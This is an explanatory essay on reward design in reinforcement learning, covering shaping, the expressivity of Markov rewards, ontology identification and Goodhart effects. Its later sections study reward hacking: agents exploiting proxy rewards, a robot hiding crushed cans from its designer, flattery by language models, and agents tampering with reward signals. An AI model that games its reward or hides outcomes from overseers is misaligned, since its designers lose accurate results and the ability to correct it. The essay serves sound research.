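Designers usually add bonuses to speed up learning, but the theorem covers only which policy is optimal in the end. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the initial values in a Q-learning agent's table of estimated returns.

Compare two such agents. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Suppose both take action a in state s, receive r from the environment and arrive in s′. Write Q for the first agent's estimates and suppose that the second agent's are still Q + Φ. Each agent corrects its estimate by a fixed fraction of an error:

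First agent: r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Second agent: r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The maximum is over the next action a′. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every a′, it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. The tables therefore continue to differ by Φ. That difference is the same for all actions in a state, so it doesn't affect an agent that chooses actions by comparing their values. Most agents choose this way, including those that usually take the action with the highest value and occasionally take a random one.

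For these agents, shaping acts as a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually corrects. Wiewiora suggests that if the agent stores its estimates in a table, the designer should initialize the table with the potentials. But in tasks where the agent must reach a goal, initial estimates that are too low can make the time it takes to first reach the goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

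The ideal guess is V*(s), the expected return of an optimal policy from s. In the example, V* is 9.8 at S, 9.9 at A and 10 at B. With these potentials, every correct move earns exactly 0, while taking the reward of 1 earns −8.8 and going back from A earns about −0.2. A one-step planner then makes no mistakes, but a designer who knows V* has already solved the problem.

### What safety across capability levels costs

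Shaping rewards can help a limited agent without changing what is optimal for a better one, but Sorg found that for some limited agents the best reward is not a shaping reward.

For a planner that looks n steps ahead, the sum above stops early:

Shaped return = return under R_O for n steps + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The planner cannot change Φ(s₀), so shaping only adds a score for the state in which a plan ends. Chess programs do the same when they stop searching and score the position they have reached. If the agent's only limit is its planning depth, using V* as the potential fully makes up for that limit, because the score accounts for the rewards beyond that depth.

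Shaping gives the same bonus to any two plans of equal length with the same first and last states, whatever happens in between. Practical planners also make mistakes in the middle of a plan. To save time, they sample a few outcomes of each action, and one unlucky sample can make a good route look bad. Unlike shaping, an unrestricted reward can correct for this at the step where it happens.

Sorg compared unrestricted rewards with shaping rewards in a five-by-five maze with eight pits that send the agent back to the start. One move in five slips sideways. The planner sampled two outcomes of each action, and the rewards adapted while it ran. The unrestricted rewards did better at every planning depth. Even with V* as the shaping potential, planning three steps ahead gave worse results than planning one, because a deeper search contains more sampling errors.

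Sorg then compared the two kinds of reward in Othello, using a planner that sampled 100 continuations before each move. Both rewards had one adjustable weight per square. The shaping reward was the change in the weighted count of pieces, while the unrestricted reward was the full weighted count after every move. When the planner looked 2 moves ahead, the unrestricted reward had no advantage. At 16 moves, it scored higher than any shaping reward against a fixed opponent. At 32 moves, the best rewards of each kind did about equally well, and Sorg suspects that the planner's errors had become too large for either to correct.

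The winning reward at 16 moves resembles the bonuses for A and B. It rewards a good position repeatedly and never subtracts that reward later. Othello games end after about 60 moves, so a stronger planner could not circle forever, but it might choose to hold good squares longer instead of winning. Shaping would rule that out, but the designer's current planner would play worse.

Learning agents can face a similar tradeoff. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent must make a long series of correct moves before it scores any points, so researchers often add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Several methods keep this bonus from changing which behavior is optimal by subtracting it later or fading it out before training ends. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the methods it tested did better than the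 unmodified bonus.

They also proved that some safe rewards are not potential-based. Their method changes the bonus only where the bonus would alter which action is best, and it did better than the unmodified bonus in the game. This is consistent with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved, because the method uses information about the particular environment. In theory, this is the exact value of each action, but in practice the agent has only its own estimates.

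Other results on learning speed are also modest. Some agents learn by adjusting their policy directly in the direction that seems to raise the return. For these agents, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that shaping leaves the average adjustment unchanged and can make individual adjustments noisier. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found in tests on a humanoid robot that shaping sped up learning only slightly compared with ordinary bonuses, but that its results depended much less on the size of the rewards the designer chose.

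### Potentials for what the agent knows

A curiosity bonus depends on what the agent has already seen, whereas the potentials so far depend on where the agent is. These bonuses can also trap an agent. If it earns reward for seeing things it failed to predict, it may never stop watching a television that changes channels at random.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend potentials to cover knowledge. They use a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, in which the state includes the whole history h of what the agent has observed and done. Learning something is then a move from one state to another, and the designer can shape it:

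F = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁)

The value of a state that includes the agent's knowledge can be divided into what the agent's physical situation would be worth if the agent had learned nothing, and how much its knowledge adds. Watching the television gives the agent information but adds no value, because the agent cannot use the information to earn more reward.

The terms cancel as before, so shaping doesn't change which learning procedures have the highest expected return over a range of possible environments. Lidayan and colleagues tested this with two slot machines, one paying 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. A training algorithm had to find a strategy for ten pulls without knowing which machine was which. When the potential was the number of pulls of whichever machine paid out first, the algorithm found the optimal strategy faster than it did without shaping. When they used that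 number directly as a reward, the algorithm settled on a strategy that relied too heavily on that machine, even when it was the worse one.

That result concerns the whole learning process. If the designer cares about the policy at the end of training, the potential must also be bounded and never fall. Over an episode, the shaping rewards cancel except for the potential at the start and the end, so a policy can gain from them only by raising the potential. Because the potential is bounded and never falls, it can rise by a given amount, say 0.01, only a limited number of times. Eventually, no policy can use shaping rewards to make up for a loss of more than 0.01 in real return.

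In the Mountain Car task, a weak car in a valley must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to reach a flag on the other. It loses 1 point per step until it arrives. Lidayan and colleagues tried three ways of using its distance from the valley floor:

- As a direct reward, the distance taught the agent to avoid the flag, because reaching it ended the payments.
- As an ordinary potential, the distance was safe but did not help. This may be because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back down.
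- As a potential based on the greatest distance so far (smoothed over time), it helped the agent learn to reach the flag sooner, and the agent did not start avoiding it.

### Agents that are only nearly optimal

Shaping preserves the differences in return between policies as well as their order. In the example, an unlimited planner's return from A is 9.9, and going back to S once before finishing lowers it by only about 0.2, whatever the potentials are. An agent that ignores differences that small could go back every time it reaches A and never finish.

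*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma et al., 2024) studies reward designs that tolerate more error. The designer has a fixed budget of extra rewards to place in the environment of an agent that already has its own reward. For example, the designer could be a network defender who uses fake computers to draw an attacker away from the real ones.

A design that adds no more reward than it needs to can leave the agent indifferent. In the S-A-B example, a bonus of exactly 1 for entering A makes the one-step planner's two options equal, so whether the designer gets the 10 or the 1 depends on how the agent breaks ties. The design can fail in the same way if the designer has slightly misjudged the agent's reward or the agent is slightly careless. Wu and colleagues therefore look for a design that stays some distance from every such tie and still gets the designer the best possible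 result. They prove that one exists if the designer could reach that result without spending the whole budget, assuming that ties go the designer's way. They also prove that if no such design exists, no design is safe against ties.

The margin protects against small departures from the agent the designer had in mind, but not against a large increase in planning depth. The one-step planner needs a bonus of more than 1 for entering A, and any such bonus makes the loop worth more than 50 to an unlimited planner.

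An expert designer can choose rewards that keep the right policies optimal and also give a particular learner useful feedback. Devidze (2024) looks for such rewards in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, in one version adapting them as the learner improves. But in these methods the designer already knows the optimal policy and its value.

### Mistaking value for reward

The designer added the bonuses for A and B on purpose, but it is easy to add such bonuses by accident. A state can seem good because it leads to something good, and the designer may then reward the state itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even slightly confusing means with ends can produce the worst possible policy.

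Their environment has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a *common state*, where the reward is 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability ε of taking it to an *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the *terminal goal*, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step. The best policy always tries to leave the common state and then moves on to the terminal goal. It averages ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, which is about 9.8 if M is 1,000 and ε is 0.01. The worst policy stays at the instrumental goal and averages −1.

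Marklund and colleagues define the confusion as a mixture of reward and value, up to a change of scale and an added constant:

R̂ = (1 − β)R_O + βV*

Here V*(s) is how much more than the average the agent can expect to collect in total if it starts from s and behaves optimally. With the numbers above and β = 0.02, so that the mixture is only 2 percent value, the proxy is:

| State | R_O | V*, counted from the common state | R̂ |
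|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 979.4 | 18.6 |
| Terminal goal | 1,000 | 990.2 | 999.8 |

An agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects 18.6 per step under R̂, while one that always moves on collects about 10 because it spends nearly all its time in the common state. An agent that maximizes R̂ therefore stays, and the designer gets −1 per step. With these numbers, this happens once value makes up just over 1 percent of the mixture. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed β, however small, once M is large enough and ε small enough.

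The same proxy helps a very short-sighted agent. Under R_O, an agent that considers only the next state's reward never tries to leave the common state, because the instrumental goal carries a penalty of 1. Under R̂, it sets out for the instrumental goal and then moves on to the terminal goal for the larger reward, so it follows the best policy. But an agent that looks two steps ahead under R̂ gets stuck at the instrumental goal, because it always plans to stay one more step and then leave.

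According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable if the agent cannot visit the most rewarding states often but can keep returning to states with high value and low reward. The S-A-B example fits because collecting the reward of 10 ends the episode, while the agent can enter A any number of times.

A reward learned from people can contain this mixture even if nobody intended it. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like the taste, or may dislike it and want to stay healthy. A common method shows people pairs of short clips of behavior and assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward. If people also consider where each clip leaves the agent, this assumption is wrong. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and one-step clips from the same starting state, the learned reward can equal V* plus a constant, so the mixture is all value. In their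 environment, an agent given this reward stays at the instrumental goal even when M is only slightly above 1.

In a case from 2018, an agent learned *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward based on human feedback. To finish the level, it had to climb a ladder and get a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward favored being close to the key. A hypothetical example is an AI therapist that treats compulsive handwashing by asking patients to wait a minute before washing, then longer. If it is rewarded for each short success and the rewards stop when the patient recovers, it may never ask for longer waits.

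The theorem about small mixtures applies only to the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value, and they leave a more general theorem to future work.

Shaping with V* as the potential also brings value into the reward, but it preserves the optimal policies because it adds reward only when value increases and subtracts reward when value decreases. Marklund and colleagues cite a related result from Knox and colleagues (2024) about the *optimal advantage*, which measures how far an action falls short of the best one available. Using it as the reward also preserves the optimal policies, but agents did poorly in several tasks when the learned reward only approximated it. A designer who adds a potential knows how much to subtract when the agent leaves a state, but someone who has learned R̂ from human choices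 does not, because they don't know how much of R̂ is value.

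## Whether the designer's objective can be written as a reward

The results so far assume that the designer's objective, R_O, is a reward function. Under that assumption, the designer of a fully capable reward maximizer can do no better than to give the agent R_O as its reward. If the objective can't be written as a reward function, the designer has to settle for some other reward, however capable the agent is.

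In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. If he is right, a designer's objective can always be written as a reward. A designer could run into three different problems. There may be no reward that matches the designer's preferences. The matching reward may depend on facts that the agent cannot observe. Or the designer may know exactly what to ask for but be unable to state it in terms of the agent's model of the world.

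### Different music in two rooms

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to an agent, Bob, by choosing a reward. They allow Alice only *Markov rewards*, which depend on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, but on nothing earlier. The can robot's reward is of this kind. Alice's task can take three forms:

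- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every policy in the set must have a higher return than every policy outside it. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie for the best return.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice might call some policies great, some good and some terrible, and have no opinion about the others. The returns must agree with this ordering.
- **An ordering of trajectories**, meaning particular sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. Alice could use one to ask for a safe arrival at the goal in under thirty steps, or just a halfway point in under twenty.

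For each of the three forms, Abel and colleagues found a task that no Markov reward expresses. One example with two states and two actions covers them all. In everyday terms, a robot walks back and forth between a kitchen and a study and plays either jazz or classical music on each visit. The designer wants different music in the two rooms and doesn't care which room gets which.

Let j₁ and c₁ be the rewards for jazz and classical music in the kitchen, and j₂ and c₂ the rewards in the study. If the robot starts in the kitchen, the four policies have these returns:

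| Kitchen | Study | Acceptable | Return, times (1 − γ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz | Classical | Yes | j₁ + γc₂ |
| Classical | Jazz | Yes | c₁ + γj₂ |
| Jazz | Jazz | No | j₁ + γj₂ |
| Classical | Classical | No | c₁ + γc₂ |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to j₁ + c₁ + γ(j₂ + c₂), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. For both acceptable policies to beat both unacceptable ones, their total would have to be higher, so no choice of rewards can achieve this. Whether jazz is right for the study depends on what the robot plays in the kitchen, and a Markov reward for the study cannot depend on that.

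Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 sets had no suitable reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Designers do not choose policies at random, so these figures do not measure how often the problem occurs in practice.

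Several rewards together can specify objectives that a single reward cannot. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of policies that each choose one action per state, some collection of Markov rewards picks out that set. For the music robot, the designer could count jazz and classical music separately and require a minimum of each. But an agent built to maximize a single number cannot use such a specification directly.

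### The best policy is easier to express than the ranking

The designer could also pick one of the acceptable policies. If j₁ and c₂ are 1 and the other two rewards are 0, the only optimal policy is to play jazz in the kitchen and classical music in the study. A robot that fully maximizes this reward will do what the designer wants. Sorg's reward for obedience, R_π, does the same for any policy that picks one action in each state.

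However, the reward ranks the other policies incorrectly. Playing classical music in the kitchen and jazz in the study is just as acceptable, yet it now has the lowest return of the four. A robot that falls short of the optimum could end up playing jazz everywhere because that earns a higher return. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) asks for a reward that ranks all policies correctly, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best one. An agent that always finds the best policy does not need the full ranking, so this part of the problem disappears as the agent's limits are removed.

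Some objectives require the agent to consider what has already happened, but under a Markov reward, some optimal policy always depends only on the current state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to take 0 or 1. The designer wants a high average total but dislikes variation. If the chances are equal and the designer subtracts λ times the variance from the average, always taking 1 scores 1.5 − λ/4. Taking the opposite of the first number makes the total 1 every time, so it scores 1, which is better when λ is more than 2. If the state does not record the first number, no Markov reward gives the agent a reason to do this, however well it plans.

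Skalse and Abate proved related limits for whole classes of objectives. When a designer combines several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking only if the combination is a weighted sum. With few exceptions, this rules out putting safety strictly before speed or maximizing the lower of two scores. A Markov reward also generally cannot reproduce the caution of an agent that maximizes a concave function of its return, which is how economists represent someone who would take a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing. That proof covers discount factors of at least 0.5 and requires the new reward to work for every conceivable sequence of states and actions. A designer who knows a particular environment well may still find a suitable reward if few sequences can occur there.

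### Five conditions on the designer's preferences

Bowling and colleagues state exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. They begin with preferences between gambles over finite histories. The first four of their conditions come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

1. *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*: a designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
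3. *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferable.
4. *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The first four conditions guarantee a utility function u whose expected value ranks the gambles. The fifth then says

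u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and call u(t) the reward r(t). For any history h, this becomes

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Applying the rule to each step gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, which is a discounted sum of Markov rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold. The discount may vary from step to step, so this form is more general than the usual one with a fixed γ.

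The music task violates the fifth condition. The designer prefers classical music in the study after jazz in the kitchen, but jazz after classical. Under the condition, an earlier step can weaken or cancel a preference but cannot reverse it, because γ(t) cannot be negative.

Goals with a constraint can violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants to maximize its earnings while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A uses 9 units a day and earns 5, while plan B uses 12 and earns 8. The firm prefers A because B breaks the limit. Now suppose the firm flips a coin each morning to choose between following the plan and taking the day off. Plan A then uses 4.5 units and earns 2.5 on average, while plan B uses 6 and earns 4. Both are now within the limit, so the firm prefers B.

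Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether such cases count against the conditions or against the objectives. The taxi firm's limit is an ordinary regulation, and it would be odd to call the firm irrational for obeying it. The theorem settles which preferences the reward hypothesis covers, though *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the theorem as having settled the hypothesis itself.

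The theorem also needs a rule for turning preferences over histories into preferences over policies. Bowling and colleagues assume that the designer prefers one policy to another if, from some time on, the histories the first produces are always preferable to those the second produces. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this view natural but only one of the possible choices.

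### Rewards that depend on the whole history

Most of these failures come from the Markov restriction. If the reward may depend on everything that has happened, the fifth condition is unnecessary. Given a utility u(h) for every history, the designer can pay the change in utility at each step:

r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

The terms cancel as in potential-based shaping, so the total is the utility of the final history minus that of the empty one. The music task is then easy, because the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the music differs from what the robot played in the previous room. Often very little memory is enough. In a task from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), a robot must visit the coffee machine and then the office. Its position in the office isn't enough to determine whether it has earned the reward, so the task needs one extra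 bit to record whether the robot has been to the coffee machine.

In the worst case, the reward must depend on the complete history. With two observations and two actions, there are about a trillion histories of 20 steps. A learner cannot try them all, so Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. Bowling and colleagues add that a bounded agent or observer may be unable even to compute such rewards. An unbounded agent has neither problem. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines optimal policies for agents like AIXI under a broad class of utility functions over histories.

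Even so, some objectives remain out of reach. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways to specify an objective and show that no function of complete trajectories can express the wish that something happen with a probability of at least one half, with no credit for more. If a policy brings about the event with probability p, its expected utility is

p × u(event) + (1 − p) × u(no event)

which is a straight line in p, so it cannot jump at one half and stay flat on either side. Some of the 17 methods can express this wish, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable to optimize in general.

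### Facts that the agent does not observe

A reward that depends on the agent's full history still depends only on what the agent has observed. Suppose the can robot finds cans on people's desks, half of them empty and half still in use. The designer values taking an empty can at 1 and taking a can in use at −3. If the two kinds look the same to the robot's camera, any reward computed from its observations will be the same for both, however well the robot plans.

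Bowling and colleagues handle this case by applying their five conditions to the designer's observations instead of the agent's. If the conditions hold, the designer can compute a suitable reward, with any discount already included, and send it to the agent. The robot would receive 1 or −3 after each can, learn that cans on desks average −1, and leave them alone, which is the best it can do without a better camera. So R_O can be an optimal reward even when the agent could not have computed it.

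This solution needs a person or device to keep watching and sending the signal, which the agent may be able to alter. It also covers only preferences about what the designer can see. If the robot hides crushed cans behind a radiator where the designer never looks, the reward cannot reflect them.

Other objectives depend on what could happen, which nobody observes. Skalse and Abate give the example of instructing an agent to always be able to return to where it started. The agent doesn't have to return, so its history may not show whether it could have. In any one environment, the designer can list the states from which the agent can get back and penalize all the others. But the list differs between environments, and no ordinary reward function gives the right ranking in all of them. An agent with a correct model could work out the list if the designer could write a reward that refers to the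 model.

### Making diamonds with unlimited computing power

Writing a reward that refers to the agent's model is difficult even for a simple goal. *Diamond maximizer*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes MIRI's example of a program that fills the universe with diamond. The article defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and counts the atom as diamond while it is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

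This goal passes the earlier tests. It is a sum over time of a quantity that depends only on the current state of the universe, so it can be written as a Markov reward over those states. It also avoids the complexity of human values. The programmer still has to connect the definition to whatever the agent uses to represent the world.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why AIXI cannot simply be given the goal of making diamonds. AIXI's hypotheses are computer programs that predict its inputs, such as the bits from a webcam. A programmer can interpret a hypothesis's output, because it has to match the webcam data, but the rest of the program could take any form. A successful program may well contain a detailed model of nearby atoms, but there is no general rule for finding the carbon in it. Defining the goal as webcam images of diamonds would not help either, because AIXI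 could put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

Suppose the programmer instead allows only hypotheses in a known format. Each one simulates a universe of classical atoms, as physicists understood them around 1900, and marks every carbon atom with the number 6. The program can then easily count diamonds by looking for 6s bonded to four other 6s. This fails when the agent sees evidence of nuclear and quantum physics. It cannot consider a quantum universe, so the best explanation left is a universe of classical atoms containing a huge computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer. Nobody can say what it would do in the real universe, and more computing power does not correct the mistake.

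De Blanc (2011) calls this kind of event an *ontological crisis*, in which the agent replaces its model of the world and its goal may have no clear meaning in the new one. A person who learned about protons would conclude that carbon had been made of them all along and would keep making diamonds. According to Arbital, no candidate formula for that inference is known. The inference may also involve a choice that the original goal left open. For example, a diamond maximizer that discovered neutrons would have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon.

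The problem can arise without new physics. An agent with limited computing power would not model an airplane atom by atom, and it might change how it represents diamonds because it found a more efficient way. According to Arbital, such a change is likely to happen long before the agent revises its physics.

The programmers could try to solve this by restricting the agent to models with readable categories, searching each new model for something with the structure of diamond, or defining diamonds as whatever causes certain labeled pictures. The agent could also ask its programmers when it is unsure, but it would then need a definition of "programmer" that still applies when its model changes.

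A commenter on Arbital's article argues that the difficulty comes from the toy example, which leads people to write the goal directly into a fixed model of the world. An agent that had instead learned what a diamond is from its perceptions could use the same method again after its model of physics changed. The commenter still accepts that getting an agent to care about things in the world is a real problem. Learning from perceptions does not solve it, because a diamond and a convincing fake can look the same, and a more capable agent is better at making fakes.

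## How the cost of an error in the reward grows with optimization

A designer who cannot write R_O exactly has to give the agent a proxy, R̂. Whether a more capable agent then does better or worse under R_O depends on where R̂ is wrong. If the errors are small everywhere, even a perfect maximizer of R̂ loses little under R_O, but a large error somewhere the agent can reach may do no harm until the agent is good enough to get there.

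### Errors that are small everywhere

Suppose R̂ never differs from R_O by more than ε, whatever the state and action. The two returns of any policy then differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Write J_O(π) for a policy's expected return under R_O and Ĵ(π) for its expected return under R̂. Let π* be the best policy under R_O and π̂ the best policy under R̂. Then

J_O(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε/(1 − γ) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − ε/(1 − γ) ≥ J_O(π*) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

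The middle step holds because no policy has a higher return than π̂ under R̂. Each of the other two steps switches between true return and proxy return, which differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) for the same policy. An agent that maximizes the proxy perfectly therefore loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in true return.

If all of the designer's rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's return can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The loss is then at most 2ε times this limit, or 2 percent of it when ε is 0.01. An agent that falls short of the best return under R̂ by δ loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) + δ, so the guarantee improves as the agent becomes more capable and δ shrinks.

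The bound can't be made tighter in general. Suppose the agent chooses at every step between an action worth 0.6 and an action worth 0.4, and R̂ gives 0.5 for both, so ε is 0.1. The agent has no reason to avoid the worse action, and if it always takes that action, the designer loses 0.2 per step, which is 2ε.

The bound is less reassuring when even the best policy earns far less than the maximum reward. In the three-state environment of Marklund and colleagues, the proxy that was 2 percent value differed from R_O by at most 19.6, on a scale that ran up to 1,000. But the agent can collect the reward of 1,000 so rarely that the best policy averages only 9.8 per step. By the same argument as above, the loss in average reward is at most 2ε, or 39.2 per step, which is more than the best policy earns. The actual loss was 10.8 per step.

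The other difficulty is that the reward has to be accurate everywhere. If the can robot's reward leaves out the penalty for rescues, it is correct for every action except searching on a low battery, where it is too high by 1.5 on average. The robot can let its battery run low repeatedly, so this one error lowers the designer's return from 13.8 to 8.75.

Checking a reward against data does not rule out such errors. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) measures how far several rewards are from the true one in a maze, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. One of them, called Mirage, looked better than a reward fitted by regression on two kinds of data but produced much worse behavior:

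| | Mirage | Fitted by regression |
|---|---|---|
| Distance on data from random behavior | 17 | 36 |
| Distance on data from an expert | 0.05 | 34 |
| Distance on data from a mixture of the two | 397 | 26 |
| Return of an agent trained on the reward | −30 | −5 |

Only the mixed data included enough of the situations in which Mirage was wrong.

### What happens to attributes the proxy leaves out

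The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it to control the economy. *Goodhart's law* is now better known as the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Students who know more usually score higher, but a student with a strong enough incentive to score well may cheat, which raises the score without adding knowledge. Language models trained on learned rewards show similar effects, such as the padding and flattery that Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

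*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how this can happen even if the proxy is right about everything it measures. In their model, the designer values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so beyond some point the agent can increase one only by reducing another. The proxy covers only some of the attributes.

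Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but community well-being is very hard to measure. Two of the four attributes are enough to see the effect. Let x be revenue and y well-being, with neither able to fall below zero. The designer's utility is x + y, and users' limited attention requires x² + y² ≤ 100. The proxy is x alone, and the system starts with little revenue and a lot of well-being:

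| Revenue x (the proxy) | Well-being y | Designer's utility x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5.0 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 9.8 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

At first the system gains 3 units of revenue for about 1 unit of well-being, which is a good trade. By the end, it gives up 2 units of well-being for the last 0.2 of revenue. Stopping at 7.1 would have served the designer perfectly, but a system that continues to the end leaves the designer worse off than before it started.

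Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's optimization converges to a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward is at its minimum in that state. If any well-being were left, the agent could reduce it a little more and use the freed attention to earn revenue. This is not always disastrous; in the table, utility stops falling at 10 because well-being cannot go below zero.

For the loss to be unlimited, an omitted attribute must be able to fall without limit, and its decline must eventually cost more than the gains elsewhere are worth. Suppose the designer's utility is 10 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 4, and y can be negative:

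| x (the proxy) | y | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 6 | −2 | 6.0 |
| 10 | −6 | −54.0 |

Each further unit of x is worth less to the designer than the one before, and each further unit of y that the agent gives up lowers the designer's utility by twice as much as the one before. If the utility were x + y under the same limit, every trade would be one for one, and utility would stay at 4 however far the agent went.

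The general condition is that, for every utility level u, the feasible states worth at least u to the designer form a bounded region. Going far enough in any direction then leads to a state that is infeasible or worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this condition, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually drives utility below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove that this is not guaranteed without the condition.

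The proof of the first part starts from the state in the region with the highest proxy score, which exists because the region is bounded. From that state, the agent can raise the proxy score by slightly lowering an omitted attribute and raising one that the proxy measures, so the new state must lie outside the region. An agent that keeps improving its proxy score will eventually pass the best score available inside the region, and from then on the designer gets less than u. The argument holds for any search method that gets the agent close enough to the proxy's maximum.

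The uniform bound does not help in this case. The proxy's error includes any change in y, so if y can fall without limit, no finite ε bounds the error.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a designer who can replace the proxy as the agent works. At each point, the designer can reward the attributes for which an extra unit of resources currently adds the most utility. In the first example, that means rewarding revenue until it reaches 7.1 and then stopping. They prove that this increases utility at every step if the agent wastes no resources and does not change the world too much between revisions. An agent that works faster than its designer can respond violates the second condition. If the agent may also waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to turn it off immediately.

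### Proxies that no change of policy can exploit

*Reward hacking* means scoring higher on the proxy while doing worse on the designer's objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask which proxies make this impossible. They call R̂ and R_O *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′) and J_O(π) > J_O(π′)

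so that switching from π to π′ looks like progress under the proxy but makes things worse for the designer. If there is no such pair of policies, the rewards are *unhackable*.

One of their examples is a robot that may clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its total reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans:

| Attic, bedroom, kitchen under R_O | Under R̂ | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
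| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: R̂ ranks the attic above the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: R̂ ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen |

So a designer can sometimes leave out a room or round off the values, but can't easily tell in advance when this is safe.

These answers assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also randomize. In the first row, R̂ ignores the kitchen, so a policy that cleans only the attic, half of the time, is worth 0.5 under both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 percent of the time is worth 0.4 under R̂ but 1.4 under R_O. R̂ ranks the first policy higher and R_O ranks the second higher, so the proxy is now hackable.

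Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, R̂ and R_O are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. A reward of the second kind is useless as a proxy because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy over another.

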